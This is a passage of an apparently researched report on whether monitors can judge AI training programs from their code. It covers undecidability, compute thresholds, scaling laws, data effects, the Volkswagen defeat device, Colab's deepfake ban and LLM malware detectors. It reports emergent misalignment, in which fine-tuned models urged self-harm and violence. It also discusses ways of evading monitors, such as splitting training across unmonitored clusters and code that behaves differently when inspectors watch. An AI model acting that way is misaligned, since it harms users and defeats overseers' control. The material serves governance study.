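### Answering "don't know"

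A checker can avoid certifying anything dangerous if it is allowed to decline to answer. In the 2021 version of *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods might make the error rate arbitrarily low, though never zero. If the checker rejects every program it cannot prove safe, all its errors will be false alarms.

Amer and colleagues prove that for an undecidable rule, any checker that blocks every forbidden program must also block infinitely many permitted ones, though these could all be programs that nobody would want to run. The paper also shows that, for any given pattern of use and any error rate above zero, some checker blocks every forbidden program and wrongly blocks no more than that share of permitted ones. However, there is no general method for building such a checker.

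Pérez-Acle also tried methods that answer only when they can prove the answer, on all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions. They settled the safety question for 98.2% of the programs and made no mistakes. For confidentiality, they settled only 42.6% of the cases whose true answer was known. These programs are tiny, so the percentages may not carry over to real software, but the share of programs that can be settled without error depends heavily on the rule being checked.

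### Admitting only programs in a checkable form

Instead of judging every program, a monitor can require developers to write programs that it is able to judge. Pérez-Acle's theorem on admission describes when this works. Call the programs that the monitor is obliged to admit *O*, the ones it actually admits *A*, and all those that the rule permits *P*. The monitor needs

*O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*

so that it admits everything it must and nothing forbidden. A monitor that always reaches a decision can do this exactly when there is a decidable set *A* that fits between the other two. If it has to admit every permitted program, *A* must equal *P*, and for the three rules in the table that is impossible. But if its obligations are narrower, a simple list may be enough.

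Some software already works this way. The eBPF verifier, which screens small extension programs before they run inside an operating system's core, admits only those it can prove safe. Proof-carrying code does much the same with proofs that the program's author supplies. But a simple test can exclude many harmless programs. Pérez-Acle tried admitting only programs that contain no forbidden instruction, even in parts that never run. Among very small machines, this test admitted 71.9% of the safe ones with three internal states but only 47.3% of the safe ones with five.

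Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply the idea to AI models. They propose building models from parts with proven properties and ensuring that the models always stop. A typical neural network of fixed size already stops, because it performs a fixed amount of arithmetic for each output. A checker could in principle test it on every possible input, although an input of only 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of plain text, has roughly 10³⁰¹ possible values. A program that calls the model repeatedly until its output indicates that the task is finished, as AI agents do, has no such guarantee of stopping. Melo and colleagues would restore the guarantee by limiting the number of steps.

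Alfonseca and colleagues reject such restrictions for a superintelligence because they think it would need a general-purpose programming language to tackle problems such as epidemics and poverty. The Cambridge researchers answer that even a very capable AI could be designed not to run arbitrary programs. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that a proof about one fixed system may no longer hold after the system modifies itself, and that no algorithm can always predict whether a safety property will survive the next change.

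Self-modification mostly adds to the work of monitoring AI development, since every modified program needs a new approval under a whitelist anyway.

### What this means for AI development

The problem Turing described causes little trouble for a monitor checking most training programs, because they process a set amount of data and stop, and the developer can state the limit in advance. If somebody submits a training program that stops only when it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, the monitor can refuse it and ask for a simpler one. Once a regulator has approved a range of settings for a standard program, the monitor can check a new job just by comparing a few numbers with their limits. Undecidability is therefore a weak objection to licensing large, conventional training runs, but a stronger one to a blacklist that promises to let every harmless program run. Under such a blacklist,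 the monitor has to judge every program it receives and can't refuse one merely for being unsure about it.

All these theorems assume an exact rule for what is forbidden, and a monitor of AI development doesn't have one. In Alfonseca and colleagues' proof, harming humans is a single explicit operation. Pérez-Acle acknowledges that the forbidden operation in the theorems is "a specified event, not a model of harm". Deciding what counts as harm is difficult even for ordinary malicious software. Evans's example is a program that replaces the advertisements on web pages, which could be malware, an ad blocker or a trade-off the user knowingly accepted.

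Any harm from a training program comes later, through the finished model, and Amer and colleagues show why this matters for monitoring a program as it runs. If the violation is an action the monitor can recognise and stop, such as opening a network connection, the monitor can enforce the rule exactly by blocking that action when the program attempts it. If the harm lies in the content of a file, the monitor has to judge that content, and blocking particular actions is not enough. Pérez-Acle's result that monitoring catches every violation of a safety rule therefore helps little here, because the whole training run of a dangerous model might not contain a single forbidden operation.

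A rule-maker can replace "dangerous" with something exact, and the choice determines what a checker could do:

| Possible rule | What a checker could do |
|---|---|
| The program's text contains none of the listed algorithms | Decide every case, though developers can rewrite the algorithms |
| The job uses no more than 10²⁵ operations | Decide every case in principle, and easily if the program has clear limits on data and model size |
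| The program never opens a network connection | Confirm every violation by watching, but not clear every compliant program in advance |
| The program produces no model that could help design a weapon | Nothing reliable until somebody defines the rule exactly |

Pérez-Acle advises rule writers to require something that a program visibly does, such as publishing a signed attestation before it acts, since a finite record can prove that it happened. A training program might similarly have to obtain a signature on its final configuration before it first adjusts the weights. A machine could confirm that every compliant program had done so, but the signature would not show what the model could do unless somebody had assessed that separately.

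These theorems apply least well to restricted research, because whether an experiment adds to knowledge depends on what people already know. Running a program may reveal a better training method the first time, but running the same code again reveals nothing new. Rice's theorem doesn't cover this property, because it concerns only properties that depend solely on what a program does. Even a checker that could predict everything a program would do could not determine from the code alone whether the result would be new.

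## The case that the danger lies outside the code

Compute governance is the study of how governments could control AI through the chips it runs on. Many researchers in this field think a monitor would learn little from training code, even with an exact rule and programs that always stop. In their view, what a trained model can do depends mainly on the amount of computing and the data used to train it, and the source code determines neither.

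The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three drivers of progress in the most advanced AI: compute, algorithms and data. Source code contains only the algorithms. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls compute one of the most reliable indicators of a system's potential impact. It compares compute to uranium, and says that data, algorithms and trained models are harder to control than chips because people can easily share them. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes monitoring training through logs kept by the chips. It points out that training a model for social benefit takes the same hardware as training one for crime, and the two jobs differ at most in their code and data.

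### One program at two sizes

The earlier rule of thumb for training compute, six operations per weight for each token, is usually written C = 6ND. About two of the six operations process the token, and about four calculate how the weight should change.

Suppose that a developer uses the same model definition twice and changes two settings:

| | Small run | Large run |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (*N*) | 10⁸ | 10¹² |
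| Training tokens (*D*) | 2 × 10⁹ | 2 × 10¹³ |
| Operations (6*ND*) | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Time at the pace of Olmo 3's main training | About an hour on one H100 | About six weeks on 100,000 H100s |

The large run takes 100 million times as many operations. A student could do the small one as an exercise, while the large one would need one of the biggest data centres in the world. In real software, engineers set the number of weights through a few values, such as the number and width of the model's layers, which anyone could edit in a minute. A monitor that read only the model definition would find the same text for both runs.

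The example is less of a problem for a monitor that also reads the configuration, since it can multiply the two numbers. But that monitor is then measuring compute, which doesn't require understanding the rest of the program.

### How well compute stands in for danger

The European Union's AI Act already uses compute in this way. As *Beyond Training* (2026) explains, the law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and it gives the developer extra duties. The large run above would use twelve times that much compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that regulators rely on developers to report their own figures.

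The number of operations is only a proxy for danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says this proxy is popular because fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring compute, developers can estimate it before they build a model, and whoever runs the data centre may be able to check it. But the report advises against using compute alone, partly because different kinds of model need very different amounts.

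In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) measured how closely compute tracks ability in 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Compute explained only 32% of the variation across all the models, but accounted for 80–90% of performance at the frontier. Even after allowing for developer and release date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th. A compute threshold should therefore work best for the most advanced models and worst for smaller ones trained unusually well. MMLU-Pro doesn't measure danger, though, and Scher and Thiergart say only that the size of a training run is "sometimes a proxy for risk".

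Distillation improves a small model by training it on a larger model's answers. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) describes a distilled model with 8 billion weights that scored 86% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. A model with 235 billion weights scored 85.7%, after nearly 60,000 times as much training compute. That ratio presumably counts only the distillation of the small model, because if both models had been trained from random weights on the same amount of text, their sizes would account for a factor of at most about 30. A threshold that counted only the latest run would therefore miss nearly all the compute behind the small model.

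*Beyond Training* also cites a list by Pistillo and Villalobos of ways to reach frontier capabilities below the threshold. The list includes reusing parts of existing models and letting a finished model compute for longer on each question, which adds ability through computing done after training ends.

### Traces of a large run

Defenders of code inspection can reply that a very large training run needs special code. At two bytes per weight, a model with 10¹² weights takes up 2,000 gigabytes, while an H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory. The program therefore has to split the model across chips, pass intermediate results between them and combine the changes to the weights.

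*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese language model, describes elaborate code for splitting a model across chips. The engineers divide the model's layers into stages that run on different chips, but some layers share components with layers on another stage. Their code puts a copy of each shared component on every stage that needs it and keeps the copies consistent throughout training. Somebody training a model with 10⁸ weights on one chip has no reason to write this code, and an experienced reader would recognise its purpose.

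The reply works best for clearing harmless programs. At Olmo 3's pace, the large run would take one H100 about 12,000 years, so a monitor concerned only with large runs could safely pass a program that could not use more than one chip.

Finding such code is weaker evidence, because public libraries include it and many small jobs contain it without needing it. A developer could also spread a large training run over several small, unmonitored clusters. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers this one of the main ways to train a dangerous model under a treaty. It would require code for training across distant sites, which is also specialised and may be a more useful sign than code for training within one data centre.

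### The same code with different data

Two training runs that use the same code and the same amount of compute can produce models that behave very differently. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported an example. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model a little further on a narrow set of examples, all of them computer code with security flaws. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated eradicating humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

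Domingues and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to testing what a monitor could learn from code. They fine-tuned eight openly available models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect. For 12 of the datasets they also did a control run with the same prompts, settings and random seed, but with good answers in place of the harmful ones. They then tested the models on subjects outside the training data, using 3,202 test items that covered eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination. If *r* is the rate of bad answers before fine-tuning and *r′* the rate afterwards, their score is

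shift = (*r′* − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model misbehaves every time. The control runs had shifts near zero. With the harmful answers, the average shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. A shift of 0.565 would take a model from 10% bad answers to about 61%.

A monitor comparing a harmful run with its control would have found the same program and configuration. Only the answers in the data file differed. The starting weights also mattered, as the gap between Qwen and Ministral shows, although Domingues and colleagues suspect their fine-tuning method reached less of Qwen's unusual design.

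The effect is also less consistent than the original experiment might suggest. When Domingues and colleagues asked their models Betley's eight original questions, the models trained on insecure code gave essentially no misaligned answers, even though discrimination had risen by 0.18 on the fuller test. They trained each combination only once and used language models to grade the answers. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. Some earlier work had found that a little training on good examples reverses the misalignment, but this rapid recovery largely disappeared when Rao and colleagues controlled for the length of the answers.

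These doubts don't strengthen the case for inspecting code. If a detail as minor as the length of the answers can change the outcome, a monitor has even more reason to look at the data. Reading the data may not be enough either, since Domingues and colleagues cite experiments in which examples that each looked innocent caused emergent misalignment.

The starting weights may offer some warning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning, and could use it to predict how well aligned the answers would be after fine-tuning.

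### What scaling laws can forecast

Developers do have a way to forecast part of a training run's result. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many past runs, that predicts a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published one of the best-known examples, often called the Chinchilla law:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

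The first term is the uncertainty that even the best model would have, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second shrinks as the model gets more weights, and the third as it gets more data. For the two runs in the table above, the formula gives a loss of about 3.49 for the small model and 1.80 for the large one, which means they would give the correct next token a probability of roughly 3% and 17%. The large model's figures are a long extrapolation, and the constants apply to one type of model and one mix of text.

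A monitor could do this calculation before training starts and still not know whether the model could write malware, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that this average falls smoothly as models grow, while performance on individual tasks may improve, level off or get worse. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined existing data on how task performance relates to loss. They found that a simple linear law fit closely in only 39% of cases, and that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

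Data seems to explain part of the problem. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that models with nearly the same loss can differ substantially on tasks. But according to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), models with the same loss have similar abilities as long as the mix of training data stays fixed, even if they differ in size or design. Its explanation is that the data determines a curve of capabilities, the loss determines where a model falls on that curve, and the scaling law determines the resources needed to reach that point.

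If that is right, the training algorithm in the source code mostly affects how efficiently a developer can reach a given level of ability. To predict what the model will be able to do at that level, a monitor would need the training data and, ideally, tests of other models trained on it. Later stages of training add more uncertainty. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites studies in which these stages brought out latent abilities, so that models with similar compute differed widely in what they could do.

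### Predicting an experiment from its code

A skilled reader might be able to forecast what a formula can't. Researchers have tested this because many promising ideas fail and each trial uses chip time.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could compare research ideas from descriptions rather than code. The models were given two ideas at a time, such as two methods for getting round a chatbot's safeguards, and asked which had done better on a set of tests. Leading models of the time did no better than chance, even when they could look up earlier papers. Wen and colleagues then trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs, and with the same search tool it chose correctly in 77% of 1,585 newer ones. On 45 pairs about language processing, it scored 64.4%, while majority votes of five specialists scored 48.9%,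 about the level of chance. The difference is only seven pairs, so the size of the system's lead is uncertain. The system also scored 63.6% on unpublished ideas.

In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict which of two programs would do better. AI agents had written the programs for 26 machine-learning tasks. The best model was right in 61.5% of 18,438 comparisons when it also had a report describing the data. In a smaller test, it scored 56.7% with only the task description and the code, about seven percentage points better than guessing. Adding the data report raised its score by almost five more points, to 61.3%.

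Newer models predict better. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, showed five leading models a working program, its score and an exact edit to the code, then asked for the new score. Claude Opus 5.5 did best across the 269 edits. It was right 82% of the time about whether the score would rise or fall, and its predictions captured about half of the variation in the results (R² = 0.49). Its accuracy varied by task, with an R² of 0.94 for classifying toxic comments but only 0.39 for identifying dog breeds. All five models underestimated large changes. When an edit improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted an improvement of about 1.2. This is a serious weakness in a monitor, which most needs to catch the rare large improvements.

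The effect of an edit also depends on the program it changes. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example involving Muon, a method for updating weights. A simple statistical method predicted that a variant of Muon would improve nanochat, because similar edits had mostly helped in other training programs. But nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made it worse. A language model that had seen nanochat's set-up, but no records of past experiments, predicted the size of the decline almost exactly.

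Such records usually help a lot. Wang and colleagues collected 2,653 of them from nine research projects and measured how well a model could rank new experiments by their results, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than random. Giving the model earlier results from the same project raised its average score from 0.51 to 0.77. In one project they compared 13 language models, and the weakest with records ranked experiments better than the strongest without them.

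Some prediction error is impossible to remove because experiment scores vary by chance. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models could predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and from earlier results in the same project. Jaffe and Sherburn also repeated 24 experiments nine times each with new random seeds to measure the chance variation. The models had closed about half the gap between the error from guessing that the score would stay the same and the error that chance alone would cause. If the trend continues, Jaffe and Sherburn expect models to close 90% of the gap by October 2030.

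AI readers can therefore get real information from code and descriptions, and they are improving. But in these studies, they had to predict how an experiment would score on a known test, usually compared with a known starting point, and nobody was trying to deceive them. A monitor would have to judge whether a new model will gain an ability that its developer may never have measured or may want to hide.

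### Efficiency gains that a compute limit misses

A compute limit counts operations regardless of how much each one achieves, so the code matters a great deal here. This is the weakest point in the case that the danger lies outside the code.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a wide 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The central estimate is equivalent to a reduction of about 2.7 times a year, and Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60 times.

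Suppose a government wants to prevent the training of a model that currently takes 10²⁵ operations. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, a developer could train an equally capable model with about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations after two years. At sixty-fold a year, it would take only 2.8 × 10²¹. The government would have to keep lowering its limit on compute without knowing how fast to lower it. Barnett warns that such limits would probably become unworkable at some point, for instance if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a dangerous model. Barnett therefore expects that a lasting halt would also need limits on research.

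Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, studied where past gains came from by changing one component of a small language model at a time and measuring how much compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements they tested cut the compute needed by less than half. The components included the optimiser, which decides how to update the weights, and the activation function, a simple formula applied inside each layer. A programmer can often change one of these in a few lines.

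Small gains add up, but not as fast as multiplying them would suggest. Gundlach and colleagues expected all the changes together to give a 21.7-fold saving but measured 7.9-fold. Six gains the size of the 11% that Karpathy's agent achieved would halve training time if they combined perfectly, but this result suggests they might not.

On a logarithmic scale, two changes accounted for 88% of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. The larger was the switch from the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time, to the Transformer, on which today's chatbots are based. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a relatively high loss, 29 times less to reach a lower one, and, by extrapolation, about 77 times less at the scale of 2017's training runs. A monitor that had compared the two designs in a small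 sandbox would have badly underestimated the Transformer's advantage at larger scales.

The other change, which made the Chinchilla law famous, was a better balance between model size and training data. Developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little data. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that correcting the balance was worth a factor of 3.7 by 2023. In the formula C = 6ND, a developer who halves the model size *N* and doubles the amount of data *D* leaves the compute *C* unchanged. A regulator counting operations would have seen no difference, and a monitor reading the source code would have found the same program, because the improvement came from choosing better values for *N* and *D*.

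### What a monitor would need besides the code

To estimate what a model will be able to do, a monitor would first need to know the total compute, including the compute used to produce the starting weights and any larger model that supplied training examples. It could then set aside most small jobs, provided that the rule is about the model and not about what its developer might learn from an experiment. For the remaining jobs, it would need the data for every training stage, because a fine-tuning set that is tiny compared with the main training data can change a model's behaviour broadly. It would also need the starting weights, both to test them and to make predictions of the kind Zhang and colleagues tried.

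Judging by Wang and colleagues' results, the developer's records of earlier experiments might be the most useful addition. They would show which changes had worked, on what data and at what scale. Developers would probably resist handing them over, since a rival could use them to avoid years of failed experiments.

Forecasts would still miss some abilities, so the monitor would also have to test partly trained versions of the model. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* suggests rules that combine such tests with other evidence. For example, if a model has had more than a certain amount of reinforcement learning on writing code, a rule might forbid training it beyond a certain score on chosen tests. The source code would show that the program uses reinforcement learning, but the monitor would need the configuration to see how much, the data to see which tasks it is used for, and the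 weights to run the tests.

Even good tests of the weights would miss what people do with the model later, such as giving it more time to compute on each question. *Beyond Training* accepts compute thresholds as a first screen but argues that they don't govern what happens after training. Baker and colleagues point out that even if a government can prove a model stayed under a compute limit or scored below a certain mark, it must separately analyze whether that limit or mark addresses the risk it cares about.

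## Whether purpose can be read from source code

Unlike a compute limit, some rules depend on why people are developing or using AI. A treaty might allow research that makes AI safer but forbid research that makes it more capable, and a cloud company might allow video software but ban its use to make fake videos of real people. To enforce such a rule by reading code, a monitor would have to work out what each program is for.

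### Behaviour, use and intention

A program's purpose can mean what it does when it runs, what people could use it for, or what its author wants. For example, a short program might encrypt every file in a folder and send the key to another computer. A company could run it to protect its backups, but a criminal could also run it on a stranger's computer and demand money for the key.

| Question | Answer for the encryption program | Where a monitor would look |
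|---|---|---|
| What does it do? | It encrypts files and sends the key elsewhere | The code, its libraries and its settings |
| What could people use it for? | Backups or extortion, among other things | The code, plus knowledge of where it might run |
| What does its author want? | Possibly either | Mostly outside the code: whose files they are, who receives the key, who is paying |

A monitor that has the whole program and its input can often work out what the program does, within the limits that Turing and Rice found. Evidence of what the programmer intended is weaker. Some of it is in the names given to parts of the program and in comments, which are notes that the computer ignores. Most programmers also keep a commit history, a dated record of every change, usually with a short explanation. If one explanation was "keep this run under the reporting limit", a monitor would learn more from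 it than from the changed line. But programmers write all of this themselves, and one with something to hide can leave it out or make it up. The training data, the source of funding and the identity of whoever is running the program are often harder to fake, but a monitor has to find them outside the code.

Code may reveal little about the intention behind it. Jan Betley's team fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code to study how models go wrong, but somebody who wanted a malicious model could run exactly the same job.

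Code can still reveal intent if part of it makes sense for only one purpose. The best-documented example comes from the car industry.

### The Volkswagen software

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of cheating on emissions tests. Its diesel cars passed in the laboratory, but on the road some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Regulators ran the tests on rollers and followed a published schedule of speeds, so software in the car could recognise a test. *How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) explains how this "defeat device" worked.

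The device was part of the software in a Bosch engine computer, under the name "customer-specific acoustic condition". When the engine started, the software checked that temperatures and air pressure were within certain ranges. It then tracked the distance the car travelled over time. For each of several official tests, it contained two curves giving the longest and shortest distances that a car taking that test could have covered by each moment. While the car's distance stayed between the two curves for any of the tests, the software used its test settings. Once the distance fell outside every pair of curves, the software switched to the dirtier road settings. Some versions from December 2014 also checked whether anyone had turned the steering wheel, which a driver doesn't need to do when a car is tested on rollers.

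The best evidence of what the code was for was the match between its curves and the official tests. The name suggests a connection to engine noise, but a noise control would not need the distance schedule of an American emissions test. A monitor could recognise the match only by knowing both the tests and the code.

Contag and colleagues then built a tool, CurveDiff, to find the same device in other versions of the software. It searches for pairs of curves that the program uses at the same moment to check whether the distance lies between them, then compares those curves with the published test schedules. It successfully analysed 924 versions, typically in under two minutes each, and found a potential defeat device in 406.

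This is an impressive result for static inspection, but the researchers had a lot of help. Volkswagen had already admitted cheating. Car enthusiasts who modify their engines had been trading Bosch's internal documents online, and the researchers used these to work out by hand how the device functioned before they automated the search. They also found a different device by hand in the Fiat 500X, whose maker had publicly denied that its diesels could detect a test. It used a timer. After 26 minutes and 40 seconds, about the length of a standard test, the car cleaned its nitrogen-oxide trap less often. CurveDiff can't find this device because the device has no curves to match.

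Bosch appears to have written all the code, while the carmakers adjusted its numerical settings. In 73 of the 406 versions, those settings switched off every test profile, so the device was present but inactive. Someone reading the code without the settings could not have told these versions from the other 333.

Even knowing exactly what the software did would not always have shown whether it was legal. According to Scientific American, cars commonly and lawfully adjust their emissions controls, for example when climbing a steep hill. The American rule prohibits devices that weaken those controls in normal driving, but it makes exceptions, such as for protecting the vehicle from damage. After the scandal, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. According to the University of Michigan, about 90% exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory,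 and their makers claimed that the devices responsible were exempt. Judging such a claim requires evidence about what would damage the engine, and the software doesn't contain that evidence.

Under a rule about effects, the inspector at least does not have to prove intent. Between 1991 and 1995, General Motors sold Cadillacs that burned a richer fuel mixture when the air conditioning was on. The change fixed a stalling problem but pushed carbon monoxide emissions above the limit. Regulators missed it at first because they tested cars with the air conditioning off. The company still had to pay an $11 million fine and recall the cars, even though its reason for the change was innocent.

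*Catching defeat devices*, from the research group the International Council on Clean Transportation, proposes finding these devices through a series of tests on the vehicle itself, because outsiders have trouble evaluating such complex code. An AI regulator could similarly test a finished model, but by then the training run that a rule was meant to prevent would be over.

### Deepfakes on Google Colab

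Google already tries to enforce a rule about the purpose of other people's programs. Its Colab service lets anyone write code in a web browser and run it on Google's hardware, including chips suitable for training AI. In 2022 Google banned using Colab to train models that make deepfakes, which are realistic videos in which software has put one person's face on another's body.

eMarketer's *Google takes a stand on deepfake AI, bans training models in lab* reported that Google said it used automated detection but would not disclose the method. DeepFaceLab, a popular deepfake program, triggered a warning, while FaceSwap, a rival program, still ran. This suggests that Google's detector was a kind of blacklist that recognised a particular program rather than deepfakes in general.

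At first the ban covered the free version of Colab, according to The Decoder. By April 2024, Google's *Frequently Asked Questions* listed "creating deepfakes" among the activities forbidden to all users, paying or not, alongside password cracking and cryptocurrency mining. Google also barred "chess training", but only on free accounts, where it wanted to save capacity for people who were actively programming. In April 2026 Google still kept its detection methods secret because, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions*, it feared that "bad actors" would exploit the details. Other services have similar rules. In June 2026, marimo's *molab restrictions on use* listed deepfakes among the abuses for which users could lose their accounts.

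A film studio making an actor look younger, with the actor's consent, might use the same program as somebody making a fake video to humiliate a former partner. The two uses differ in the pictures and the consent. Google's rule avoids having to tell them apart by banning both. That is reasonable for a company whose customers can go elsewhere, and Google's own instructions explain how to connect Colab to a computer the user controls. A government that banned every use of a program in every data centre would do far more damage to legitimate work.

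Google doesn't publish how many deepfake jobs it catches or how many harmless ones it stops, so the case shows that a company can apply such a rule but not how well the rule works. The closest evidence on error rates comes from computer security.

### Finding malicious packages

Programmers build much of their software from packages that strangers have published. The Python Package Index, or PyPI, holds more than 700,000 of them, and attackers sometimes add packages that steal passwords or take over the computers that install them. A monitor looking for malicious packages has to decide from the code whether the author meant harm.

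Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*, tested how well 13 language models could do this. Each model read one file from each of 103 small packages, ten of them malicious. The researchers varied the instructions and the amount of randomness in the answers, and scored each combination with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

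Recall is the share of malicious packages the model catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect score is 1. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 0.99 across the combinations, and the other 12 models averaged between 0.40 and 0.70.

Most of the errors were false alarms. In 51% of the combinations, more than half of the packages the model flagged were harmless, but in only 1.6% did it miss more than half of the malicious ones. A model that caught all ten malicious packages would have to flag at least 11 of the 93 harmless ones, or about 12%, for most of its flags to be wrong. Small changes could also affect the results greatly. Under the same instructions, one model scored 0 with one randomness setting and 1 with another.

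GPT-4.1's near-perfect result is encouraging, but 93 harmless packages are too few to establish a very low false alarm rate. A model that flagged 3% of harmless packages would still classify all 93 correctly about one time in 17.

In a second test, Ryan and colleagues gave the models 370 malicious packages and asked which of 47 known signs of malice each one contained. The average F1 was 0.48. The models did best with signs they could recognise from the code alone. They missed 29% of the cases where a package ran commands on the user's computer, but 88% of the cases where it included harmless features as a decoy. They missed 97% of the cases where a package imitated a popular package's name by adding a plausible word, which is hard to spot without a list of popular packages. They also mistook ordinary installation code and safe downloads for attacks. Ryan and colleagues conclude that the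 models matched familiar patterns without understanding what the program was for, and recommend using them only to select packages for human review.

A system built around a language model can do better than a model reading files on its own. *MALTOTAL* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that starts from a list of 2,147 sensitive functions, such as those that send data over a network or run a command, and uses a language model to add similar functions from outside libraries. When a program calls one of these functions, MalTotal traces backwards through the code to find where the call's data came from, which conditions had to hold and which other parts of the program were involved. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, then judges from the extracted code whether the behaviour is malicious.

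MalTotal's F1 averaged 93.1% across five programming languages. It also did well on packages published after DeepSeek-V3's release, so memory of known attacks can't explain most of its success. Comments in the code seem to have helped. When Zhao and colleagues cut the extracts to only the lines that directly affected a sensitive call, F1 fell from 94.2% to 86.5% in a test on 500 samples. They suggest that the model had lost useful context, including comments.

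The researchers then ran MalTotal on about 120,000 projects from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, at a total cost of $338. It flagged 1,553 of them, and security experts reviewed every flag:

| What the reviewers found | Projects |
|---|---|
| Malicious, and previously unknown | 564 |
| False alarms, often legitimate tools for controlling or monitoring computers | 502 |
| Set aside because their descriptions declared security testing, research or malware collection | 487 |

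The last group is the most informative about purpose. MalTotal had flagged these projects for behaviour that looked malicious, but the reviewers set them aside because of their descriptions. That was probably right in most cases, since security researchers do write attack software to test defences, but a criminal could write the same description.

MalTotal's flags were also much less reliable on GitHub than in the earlier tests. In the Python test, where about half the packages were malicious, 95.7% of its flags were correct. On GitHub, the reviewers confirmed only 36% of the flagged projects as malicious, or 68% if the self-declared security projects count as correct. The share of correct flags fell because malicious projects were much rarer in the GitHub sample, even though the false alarm rate also fell, from about 4% to about 0.4%. The sample probably still contained more malware than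 GitHub as a whole, because Zhao and colleagues had chosen projects with suspicious signs of popularity.

### Why AI development is harder to judge

A malicious package usually contains the code that does the harm. For example, a program that collects saved passwords and sends them to an unfamiliar address has few innocent explanations. But a program that trains a dangerous model reads data, does arithmetic and saves the result, as every training program does.

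This would undermine MalTotal's method in particular. The method traces backwards from sensitive functions, which leaves only a small extract to judge because most harmless code never sends data anywhere suspicious. In a training program, the obvious sensitive function is the one that updates the weights. Every training program calls it, and tracing back from it would produce most of the program, whether the job was permitted or forbidden.

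Much useful AI research looks just like dangerous AI research. A better way to train a model on people's judgements of its answers could make it more reliable at refusing harmful requests or, with different judgements, better at breaking into computers. A faster optimiser helps both a hospital training a model to read scans and a rogue project training a model that a treaty forbids. Its developers may not know or care who will use it, so even a monitor who knew exactly what they intended would not know whether it would be used for a dangerous project.

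Security researchers also have examples of malicious code to learn from. Zhao and colleagues cite a count of more than 828,000 malicious packages discovered since 2019. Nobody has a comparable collection of forbidden AI programs, partly because most of the rules that would forbid them don't exist yet. Without agreed examples, developers can't train a detector in the usual way or measure its errors.

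Purpose is also harder to read from longer code. Half the malicious packages in Ryan and colleagues' collection had 36 lines of code or fewer, and the models were worse at identifying signs of malice in longer ones. The software for a large training job is far longer, and the part that matters might be one changed formula.

Some violations would be recognisable in source code. A monitor could look for published methods on a blacklist, and for code with no good purpose except evasion, such as a program that checks whether inspectors are watching and changes its behaviour if they are. Such a program would resemble the Volkswagen device, and a monitor might find it in much the same way. But developers can disguise forbidden code, so any detector is likely to do worse against people who have studied it than it did in tests.

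### Ten forbidden jobs in a million

In the earlier example of a million programs with ten dangerous ones, nearly every alarm was false. Suppose now that the million are the jobs people start each day in the data centres a monitor covers, and that it detects 99% of the ten forbidden ones. With a false alarm rate of 1%, the share of flags that are correct is

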